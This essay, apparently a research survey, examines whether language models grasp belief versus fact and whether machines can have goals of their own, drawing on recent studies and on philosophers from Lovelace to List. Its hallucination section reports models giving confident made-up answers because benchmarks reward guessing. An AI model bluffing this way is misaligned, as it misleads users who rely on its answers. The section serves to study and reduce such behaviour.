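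James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth instead of answering "10%". Zou concludes that models don't yet have a complete or consistent picture of the person they're talking to.

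The study gives good evidence that models don't have the much more basic problem of lacking any concept of belief. When the believer was somebody else ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy, though older ones lost 15.5%. A system that couldn't distinguish believing something from its being true would fail on these questions too. Suzgun and colleagues were more pessimistic about knowledge, concluding that models have no firm grasp of the principle that people can know only what is true, though nearly every model can state it.

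Other experiments suggest that models can separate a third person's belief from reality. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes prompts in which Anna believes that a cup is one colour when it is really another. After a few examples, even models with no training as assistants could complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with her colour and "In fact the cup is" with the real one. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns, so the models couldn't simply copy from them.

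Some of this competence may come from how people use the word "thinks", since we often say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect they are wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports on 41 models that completed stories in which an object moves and a character may or may not know about it. Both models and people leaned towards the outdated location when the text said what the character "thinks". The statistics of language could in principle explain all of that effect in people, but not how strongly people respond to what the character knows. So a model could learn from text that "thinks" often goes with a mistake, and still be worse than people at working out who is mistaken.

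### Answering the wrong question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, argue that models acknowledge Mary's false beliefs but not the user's because they get confused about the task and, when asked whether the user believes X, answer whether X is true. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on KaBLE's statements, with 18 ways of expressing a belief.

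The phrasing made a big difference. With "believe", models were right 28 percentage points more often about true claims than about false ones, and with "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", they did about 14 points better on false claims. We would expect this if models were checking whether the claims were true. Suppose a user says they seriously doubt that the Sun goes round the Earth, and asks whether they doubt it. A model that considers only astronomy will find the doubt reasonable and answer yes. If the user doubts that the Earth goes round the Sun, the same model will wrongly answer no.

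The user's stated confidence also affected accuracy. The five largest models did well when it was anywhere from 0% to 80%, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, perhaps because complete confidence in a falsehood invites correction.

The models' written reasoning pointed the same way. In a sample that another model sorted by strategy, about 43% of the reasoning consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, answers that followed such checking were right 25.1% of the time, and other answers 75.8%. That doesn't prove that checking caused the errors, since some prompts might invite checking and also be harder. So Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. These were the models' average accuracies on false claims:

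| The user's words | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim infer that the models were capable of the task but confused about it. An instruction not to check facts doesn't explain what a belief is, so it couldn't have given the models a grasp of the difference between belief and fact if they had none.

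This is a good argument, but the right answer was always yes, so a model that merely echoed the user would score 100% without any concept of belief, and the instruction may have encouraged echoing. Nguyen and Salim partly address this with another experiment, in which they reduced the influence of the claim's words on the answer inside each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the user's false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy on whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so it hadn't just become more agreeable. But the method clearly worked in only one of the ten models, and it doesn't show how the instruction worked in the others. A better check would be to mix in questions like "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work.

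Still, the most likely explanation for both the models' success with Mary and the effect of the instruction is that models have a usable concept of belief, which a habit of correcting mistakes often overrides. That habit is usually good, since someone who says they believe that bleach cures colds needs correction more than confirmation. The question is also odd. People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a listener might reasonably look for another meaning. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

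### It is raining, but I don't believe it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that when we assert something, we present ourselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies what we implied by asserting the first. An actor who reads the sentence from a script implies no such belief, so there is no absurdity. To see this, one has to understand how belief relates to assertion as well as what the words mean.

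*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, using 200 everyday statements such as "The side gate is closed". Overall, the models judged that adding "but that's okay" made the most sense, followed by "but I don't believe that" and then "but it isn't". People rank the three endings in the same order. Rewording the endings made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to familiar wording.

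The next test changed the situation instead of the sentence. A teacher asks Robin to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". Models accepted this more often than the same words as an assertion, by 40 percentage points when they answered immediately and 53 when they reasoned first. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance rose by 10 points without reasoning and fell by 4 with it. The classroom setting therefore hadn't simply made the models lenient.

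This looks like a grasp of what assertion requires. But philosophers who write about the paradox also discuss reading aloud, so a model could have learned the exception along with the rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether the judgments came from reasoning about the speaker. They started from a standard formula for how a listener should interpret a sentence:

P(state | sentence) ∝ P(state) × P(sentence | state)

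The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a state is a situation the speaker might be in, including her beliefs and evidence. A state becomes more probable if a speaker in that state would be likely to say the sentence. If she would never say it in some state, the last term is zero, and the listener should rule that state out.

Suppose Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but when she looks down she can't believe it. The researchers asked models how likely she was to say various things. Most models ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is" and expected her to say that it wasn't safe. In a separate prompt, the researchers reported that Robin had said that sentence and asked what state she might be in. Many of the same models accepted that she might be in the state described above, although they had ruled out her saying the sentence in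 that state. Across the 12 states in the experiment, models that reasoned first accepted 27% to 58% of the states they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. For models that answered immediately, the range was 2% to 34%.

The 12 states also included more likely explanations for a bizarre sentence, such as reading aloud, teasing and slips of the tongue, so the models didn't have to settle for an unlikely one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which fits this conclusion, although written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect what produced an answer.

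The evidence that the models were recalling a rule is fairly strong but not conclusive. One of the 12 models was consistent in every state whether or not it reasoned first. The researchers also didn't ask people to do the more elaborate task, and people may not be perfectly consistent either. A rule that survives rewording and allows for reading aloud also captures something real about assertion. But most of these models seemed to lack a connection between the rule and their own expectations about what a speaker would say. This is much like the gap between GPT-4o's explanation of a rhyme scheme and its attempt to follow it.

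### Counting foreheads

Most of the models that Gabay and colleagues analysed did well on muddy-forehead puzzles when every player could see all the others, but much worse when each player saw only some of them. A recalled method may also explain this difference.

When everyone can see everyone else, a player needs only to count. Suppose the father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. Mia sees three muddy foreheads. She is clean if those three children say in the third round that they know, and muddy if they don't. She can follow this rule without thinking about what anyone else knows, and the same rule also works in a story about gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final.

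The rule fails when each child sees only some of the others, because the meaning of "I don't know" then depends on which child says it. Mia has to work out what each child could see and what they could have concluded from it. Gabay and colleagues think the drop in accuracy shows that models were matching puzzles to a familiar pattern. On the harder puzzles, the small model GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories, as we would expect if it relied on recognising them. But the full GPT-5 did better with new stories, which suggests that a familiar story could trigger the wrong method.

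This is good evidence that solving the easy puzzles doesn't require reasoning about knowledge. It is weaker evidence that models can't reason about knowledge, because the hard puzzles have ten players and depend on the third round of answers. Many people who understand what knowledge is would get lost in them without pen and paper. More recent models may also do better than GPT-5.

### Beliefs that guide answers

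A system can't govern its beliefs unless it has something like beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for them inside three open-weight models. They define a belief as any representation that arises inside a model in response to a prompt and guides what the model does next, whether or not the model treats it as true. They tested one item from a list of possible signs of consciousness, but they don't claim that any model is conscious.

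In a typical case, the researchers tell a model that the capital of France is New York, and then ask what the capital of France is. While the model reasons, they copy its internal activity, step by step, into a separate run of the same model, which turns the activity into words. The score for Paris is the proportion of these readings that mention Paris, and New York gets a score in the same way. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number if the true answer dominates and a negative one if the false answer does. These are the median results for two of the models, Gemma and Llama, over 300 factual questions that they could answer correctly when left alone:

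| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A false answer from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| A false answer with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| A false answer from the *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models gave more weight to the encyclopedia than to the anonymous post, as they should. But the source made much less difference than the presence of a false answer. In Gemma, the anonymous post was typically enough to make the false answer dominate. People who know that Paris is the capital of France wouldn't give up that belief so easily. They might play along with someone who seemed to want them to, though, and a model may be doing something similar.

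To test whether these representations guide answers, the researchers strengthened whichever one had lost. This shifted the odds of the final choice towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures include cases where the answer stayed the same.

They also tested whether models can detect which answer is dominating their own activity. Each model saw 30 prompts labelled low, medium or high for how strongly a particular answer had dominated its activity, then labelled new prompts without being told what the labels meant. Gemma and Llama were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and each predicted its own states better than the other's. When the researchers strengthened the false answer inside Gemma without changing the text, the share of prompts it labelled "high" for that answer rose from 17%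 to 47%, which shows that the labels depended partly on the model's internal activity.

At least for these models, the results count against Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's view that nothing inside a model corresponds to being sure or unsure. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say more work is needed to confirm that a separate monitoring mechanism exists. The results don't show that models govern their beliefs well, because a belief in this sense only needs to guide an answer, whether it came from evidence or a Reddit post.

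### Why models guess

One of the simplest epistemic standards is to admit when you don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

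Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because the tests that developers try to do well on reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected score if it guesses is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

and if it admits that it doesn't know, its score is 0. Over 100 such questions, a guesser can expect 30 points and an honest model none. The same holds for any chance above zero, however small. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

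Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 30% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 if it guesses, so it should decline. One that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

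If this argument is right, a model that invents a birthday may still be able to tell that it is unsure. It may have learned to guess, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The scoring argument is mathematical, though, and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from such tests.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behaviour with a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as

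incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines to answer 25, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it got only 10% of the questions wrong.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) had the lowest guessing rates on the test, at 4%. Other leading models have guessed far more often.

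How much a model knows and how often it guesses are different things. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their guessing rates were 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy improved only modestly. Such a large drop in guessing, with so little change in knowledge, suggests that how often a model guesses depends on how developers train it.

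But a low rate doesn't prove good judgment. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%. Wrong answers also aren't always guesses. Someone who reads the wrong time from a stopped clock may be sure of it, and the test would count her answer the same as a bluff.

Varying the penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would help show whether a model uses judgment or habit in deciding when to answer. A model that guesses or declines only out of habit would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. If instead its answers depended on how likely it was to be right, it would decline more often as the penalty rose, and a larger share of its remaining answers would be correct. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way.

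## The argument that a machine's goals always come from elsewhere

If language models guess because developers score them on tests that reward guessing, the habit comes from the people who chose the tests. Many people think that everything a machine pursues likewise comes from somebody else, so a machine can't have a goal of its own. Another argument for the same conclusion is that nothing can matter to a machine because, unlike a living thing, it has nothing to lose.

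### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. Turing (1950) quoted this remark and gave several replies.

One of Turing's replies to Lovelace was that she had no evidence of machines that could originate anything, which doesn't show that such machines are impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed and the right program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then the Engine could have too.

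Turing also said that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. People who think that our own instructions can't surprise us assume that we see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it, which is the unrealistic assumption behind the problem of logical omniscience. But surprising behavior is poor evidence that a machine has a goal. Nobody would say that a goal guided the short program Turing wrote for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, even though he defied anyone to predict its answers.

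Turing's most important reply was about learning. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. In a simple version, rewards make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments make it less likely. Turing tried this and managed to teach a machine a few things. He expected that the teachers of such machines would often know little about what was happening inside them, which makes it odd to say that the machines do only what we know how to order them to do.

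That is a good reply to the part of Lovelace's remark about knowing how, since engineers can train a network to recognise faces without being able to write down how it does so. But the teacher still decides what earns a reward, so a narrower version of the remark survives, which is that people determine what a machine is trying to do even if they don't know how it will do it.

### Wiener against Samuel

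The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought Lovelace's view had become dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in. His main example was programs that play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of features such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time, it stopped playing and used past games to work out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

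Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by the programmer's rules.

Turing had already described how a machine might derive an intention. In his example, the machine stores two facts, that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the instruction to do its homework, and it is built to act on any instruction it has established. Nobody programmed that instruction in directly, but people supplied everything the machine needed to derive it.

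Samuel's account fits the checkers program well. The program found weights that its programmer hadn't thought of, but it never compared winning with any other aim. Wiener also assumed that people supply the purpose. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes six months' worth of unsaleable bottles before he finds out that he should have stopped production. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an earlier draft in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what we ask, not what we ought to ask.

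But the bottle factory also shows a problem with Samuel's wording. The owner wanted to make money, and never intended to make bottles that nobody would buy, so he gave the factory a goal he didn't have himself. The fact that people gave a machine its goal therefore doesn't show that they share it.

### The argument applied to training

Today's neural networks have far more weights than the checkers program, and people often describe them as wanting things. Hill, in *Whence Machine Volition?*, objects that a network doesn't want to learn what a zebra looks like, because its code only raises or lowers weights after comparing numbers. The machine's apparent will is the product of an earlier human will.

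Hill also asks where a want could come from in a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that follows a table of rules as it reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the want is a symbol on the tape, something must have put it there. If it is in the table, we have to ask how it got there. A random error could create the want, but that wouldn't be a deliberate choice.

For trained systems, the argument goes roughly like this:

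1. What a trained system pursues depends on its design, its training data, its rewards and the instructions it later receives.
2. People choose all of these.
3. A goal that comes entirely from other people's choices isn't the system's own.
4. So a trained system has no goals of its own.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, grants that the second step is hard to see in a language model, because its designers specify its task indirectly. They give it only the very general task of completing phrases, without listing what it should say. Jaeger argues that this task still comes from outside, and that the model can't set itself a different one, however much freedom it has in performing it.

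The argument is weak because people choose a system's rewards but not always what it learns from them. Suppose engineers reward a robot for fetching coffee, and during training the coffee is always in the kitchen. The robot may learn to head for the kitchen, and keep doing so after they move the coffee to the hall. Neither the engineers nor the robot chose that goal, which was an accident of training. The example therefore defeats the argument as it stands, but it isn't a case of a machine deciding its own goal.

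### What evolution and upbringing gave us

People didn't originate all their goals either. Our hunger comes from evolution, and many of our other aims come from our parents and teachers. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also compared designing a child machine to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. If a goal from outside can't be one's own, people seem to have hardly any goals of their own.

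Our wills could be real and still have causes outside us. Samuel left out this possibility when he argued that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about free will. If people are free even though earlier physical events determine what they do, then showing that earlier events determine what a computer does can't show that it isn't free. If randomness among subatomic particles makes us free, it could make computers free too, since they are made of the same particles.

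Defenders of the argument need to show that people and machines get their goals in fundamentally different ways. They could most naturally point out that designers have intentions and evolution does not. But a goal can be an animal's own even when people intended the animal to have it. Breeders chose a sheepdog's ancestors because they were good at herding, and a trainer rewarded the dog for rounding up sheep, yet the dog itself wants to herd them.

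Another suggested difference is that developers keep control of a model and can retrain it, while parents can't rewrite their daughter. This is a big difference in practice, but it concerns who has power over the system now rather than where its goals came from. If all of a model's developers disappeared overnight, its goals and their origin would stay the same.

A more promising difference is that people can examine the goals they were given. A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may come to value it for her own reasons, or she may give it up. But then whether a goal is someone's own depends on what they can do with it, which is similar to how some philosophers explain free will. If a machine could do the same, the origin of its goals would no longer count against it.

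The sheepdog also differs from a trained network in being alive. It had needs before anyone trained it, and it would still have them if it never saw another sheep. If this is the difference that matters, the argument from origin depends on the argument from life.

### Why things matter to an organism

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that cyberneticians saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target. Both use feedback to correct their course. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this left out what makes an action purposeful. According to *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), he argued that being able to sense and move isn't enough without a centre of "concern" between the two. An organism has to keep working to exist, and it can fail, whereas a torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running.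 Jonas concluded that an organism's most basic concern is to continue existing.

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and thought we can't fully understand ordinary stories without a stake in how life goes.

Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst, which affect how it behaves. They say that calling the effect of the thirst input a desire to drink is only a metaphor. The inputs make the path from the robot's sensors to its motors more complicated, but the label "thirst" comes from the designer. If we swapped the labels, the robot would behave exactly as before.

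What the robot lacks, on this view, is what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger explains it with a living cell, in which three processes depend on one another:

- The cell's chemistry turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules.
- These molecules fold and assemble into working parts, including the cell's outer membrane, but only if conditions inside the cell are right.
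- The membrane keeps conditions right by letting nutrients in and waste out, which keeps the chemistry going.

A car factory makes cars, but people and other machines made the factory. A cell continually makes the parts it uses to make things, and if any of these parts stops working for long, so do the others. According to Jaeger, keeping this process going is the cell's first goal, and nobody gave it that goal. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is good for the bacterium itself, not just for somebody using the bacterium.

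In his later work, Varela came to argue that organisms have purposes of their own because they produce themselves. Froese and Ziemke trace the idea back to Kant, who described a tree as both cause and effect of itself. But they don't think self-production is enough, because a system that just keeps going until it falls apart has no way of treating one situation as better than another. They think the system also needs adaptivity, roughly the ability to detect when it is heading for trouble and do something about it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, similarly holds that a self-sustaining system can regulate its dealings with the world by its own norms.

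### Is a program the wrong kind of thing?

Jaeger argues that software in particular can't be an agent of this kind. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation between program and machine. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, and those enzymes work only because the whole cell maintains the conditions they need. Putting a program in a robot doesn't remove the difference, since the program still doesn't make or maintain the computer that runs it.

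Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, John von Neumann worked out how a pattern on a grid could copy itself, and some later programs can rewrite their own rules. Jaeger thinks such simulations would always be incomplete, partly because of disputed mathematical arguments by the biologist Robert Rosen and partly because the simulated organism produces only symbols.

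The argument is weaker as a prediction about what AI can do. Jaeger saw no realistic prospect of programs that could use common sense or handle ambiguous problems, but current language models do both, though unevenly. That doesn't refute the claim about goals, because a system can be extremely capable without having anything at stake.

The claim about goals also has difficulties. Even if an organism must keep itself going, it doesn't follow that it *cares* about doing so. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the link between a precarious life and a meaningful point of view isn't logically necessary. They recommend accepting it because it makes sense of a lot of other things. Jaeger says that this sort of agency doesn't require thought or intention, so a bacterium may have goals of its own in this sense without having decided on them.

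Many human goals also have little to do with staying alive. People go on hunger strike for causes they believe in, and we don't think those goals are any less their own. So even if only living things can have goals, serving survival can't be what makes a goal someone's own.

Some writers in this tradition therefore look for goals above the level of chemistry. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, locate them in patterns of perceiving and acting that support one another. In a well-known experiment, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another, but still reaches for the first. Barandiaran and Rama consider this a real error by the baby's own standards, because the baby's habits and goals no longer match. Di Paolo asks whether habits might be a self-sustaining form of identity beyond the organism. If they are, it is less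 obvious why a robot would need metabolism to have goals.

### Machines that keep themselves in balance

Engineers have built machines that regulate their own internal states since the 1940s. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, from 1948, had four connected units, each with a needle that the others could push. When a needle moved too far from the centre, its unit switched to a new setting, more or less at random, and kept switching until all four needles settled. If Ashby reversed some of the connections, the machine would usually find a new balance without instructions for doing so. But Jonas's point about the torpedo also applies here. If the homeostat never found a balance, the needles would stay at the edge and the machine would be undamaged.

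In a later experiment, Di Paolo gave a simulated robot artificial neurons that changed their connections whenever their activity went outside a certain range. The robot could find its way to a light. When he swapped its left and right sensors, it at first moved away from the light, but over time it could recover, even though it had never met that problem before. However, the link between keeping neural activity within range and approaching the light existed only because Di Paolo had selected robots that did both.

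Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how to base reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on bodily needs. In a simple version with one need, the reward for an action is

reward = |ideal level − level before| − |ideal level − level after|.

Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 80%. Charging from 40% to 60% brings it from 40 points away to 20 points away, so the reward is 20. Charging from 70% to 90% leaves it 10 points away, as before, so the reward is 0. The same amount of electricity earns a large reward when the battery is low and none when it is nearly full, much as food is worth more to us when we are hungry. This improves on a fixed reward for charging because the value of an action depends on the robot's own condition.

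The ideal battery level is still a number that somebody typed in. If a programmer changed it from 80% to 12%, the robot would run its battery down to 12% just as reliably. Nobody can change the ideal human body temperature this way, because our proteins begin to fail at 45°C.

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a physical stake in what they do by making them vulnerable, whereas engineers usually make them tough. The robots would have soft materials that can tear and sensors throughout to detect the damage, so they would have to look after their bodies to keep working. Man and Damasio hoped that this might give robots something like feelings. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, also presents self-concern as a direction for AI with a body.

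### Does a simulated need count?

If something needs water, then without water it will die, break down or lose some ability. By this standard, a number that affects behaviour isn't enough to make a need. The robot with an input for thirst doesn't need water, because nothing happens to it if it never gets any. The robot with the battery does need electricity, though it doesn't need its battery to be at 80%.

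It is harder to say what a purely simulated creature needs. Suppose a program deletes a creature when its simulated food runs out. The creature doesn't need real food, any more than a simulated storm makes the computer wet. But if the creature is a pattern in the computer, that pattern really ends when the program deletes it, and simulated food would have prevented this. So in a sense the creature needs simulated food. This need is very weak, because the programmer could remove it by deleting one line of code, or restore the creature from a copy.

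We shouldn't put too much weight on the fact that people can stop and restart a machine. A dried tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can also shut down almost all its chemistry for years and revive when it gets wet. It differs from the simulated creature in that its needs follow from how its body works, not from a rule that someone could change while leaving everything else as it was. One of Man and Damasio's robots would also have needs of this kind, because a tear in its skin would damage it regardless of its program. The robot wouldn't produce its own skin, so Jaeger would deny that it was an agent, but it is hard to see why something has to make its own parts in order to need them.

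A car needs oil, however, and nobody thinks it has a goal of getting some. The vulnerable robot would be different because it could detect its needs, act on them and learn from the results. That seems enough for it to have the modest goal of keeping itself in working order. Its behaviour wouldn't settle whether it would mind being damaged, which is a question about feeling.

By this standard, a language model on its own has no needs that guide what it does. A conversation leaves its weights unchanged, whether its answers were good or terrible. If only a system with something to lose can have goals, today's models have none. But needs don't explain how anyone *decides* on a goal. Nobody chooses to be hungry, and a robot that had to protect its skin would have one more goal it hadn't chosen.

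## The argument that a machine can have goals of its own

On one view, a goal belongs to a machine if it guides the machine's behaviour, for example by making the machine change its plan when something gets in the way. Under this view, it doesn't matter where the goal came from or whether the machine is alive.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses an example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. A language model handled each resident's reasoning, and the program stored the resident's memories and plans as text. People wrote an initial description for one resident that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. In unscripted conversations, the resident invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like, then used their answers to plan the party.

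### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. To predict a chess program's next move, we could trace the electricity through its circuits or work through its code. It is usually much easier to assume that the program wants to win, believes its queen is in danger, and will respond sensibly. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires.

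We can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett's answer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. To understand the thermostat, we only need to know that it turns the heating on below 20 degrees. But unless we say that the Smallville resident wants the party to happen, little connects the resident's many conversations.

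Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, think prediction isn't enough. They say a system with a desire must contain something that represents what it desires and helps cause its behaviour. Block's machine is a good reason to agree with them. We could predict its replies by assuming it wants whatever Aunt Bertha wants, although it contains only an enormous list of conversations. The Smallville resident passes this stricter test easily, because its goal is a sentence that the program consults when it makes plans. For a language model on its own, researchers have to look for the goal in the network's activity.

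In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply both approaches to language models. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their best evidence that models do have them is the behaviour of coding agents, which divide a large job into parts, write a plan, test the results and try something else when the plan fails.

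### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's method to decide whether a machine has free will. It must meet three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. If you raise your arm to vote yes, you wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and you would still have raised it if the circumstances had been slightly different.

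List thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents in this sense. The other two conditions are then fairly easy to meet, because explaining an action by a goal normally assumes that the agent had options and that the goal affected which one it chose.

List argues that a computer can have options even if its exact state determines what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a delivery robot wants to reach a door and knows two equally short routes. Its goals and beliefs leave both routes open, even if the exact contents of its memory guarantee that it will turn left. The second route is open only in a description that leaves out these details, which a sceptic could object to, but our explanations of human choices also leave out the details of the brain.

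List doesn't attribute free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, because we can explain them well without it. In the first draft of the article, List required that it be "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as an agent that makes choices. Later drafts require only "good explanatory reasons" to see it that way. Under the stricter requirement, we would no longer count as having free will if scientists became able to predict people entirely from their neurons, even though nothing about us would have changed. List partly avoids this problem by allowing that a good explanation may be only evidence of free will, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

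Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some agents based on language models already have what he calls functional free will. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that two examples seem to meet all three of List's conditions: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's drones. He thinks we need to assume that such systems have free will to understand and predict them. He adds that this wouldn't excuse their developers, just as blaming a dog for biting a child doesn't excuse its owner.

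A machine could meet all three conditions for free will without ever having chosen a final goal, because the conditions concern the choice of actions. List imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. The drone may choose how to respond, but somebody else decided that it should guard the coast.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List's account partly by appealing to the philosopher Robert Kane's problem of origination, which is roughly whether an agent is the ultimate source of its own will. This is close to the argument that a machine's goals always come from elsewhere. List's reply to demands that an agent be this kind of source is that people couldn't meet them either.

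### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to give robots free will because he thought it would make them more useful. McCarthy (2000) found the simplest expression of free will in a remark by four-year-old Sarah McCarthy, "I can, but I won't."

McCarthy defines what a machine can do by imagining that we disconnect its outputs and send any signals we like in their place. If some sequence of signals would bring about a result, the machine can bring it about. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds whatever number a small device sends it. The device always sends 2 first, and the counter never goes down, so it will never show 1. But it would have shown 1 if we had disconnected the device and sent 1 instead. The device therefore can make the counter show 1 but won't, even though nothing in the system is random.

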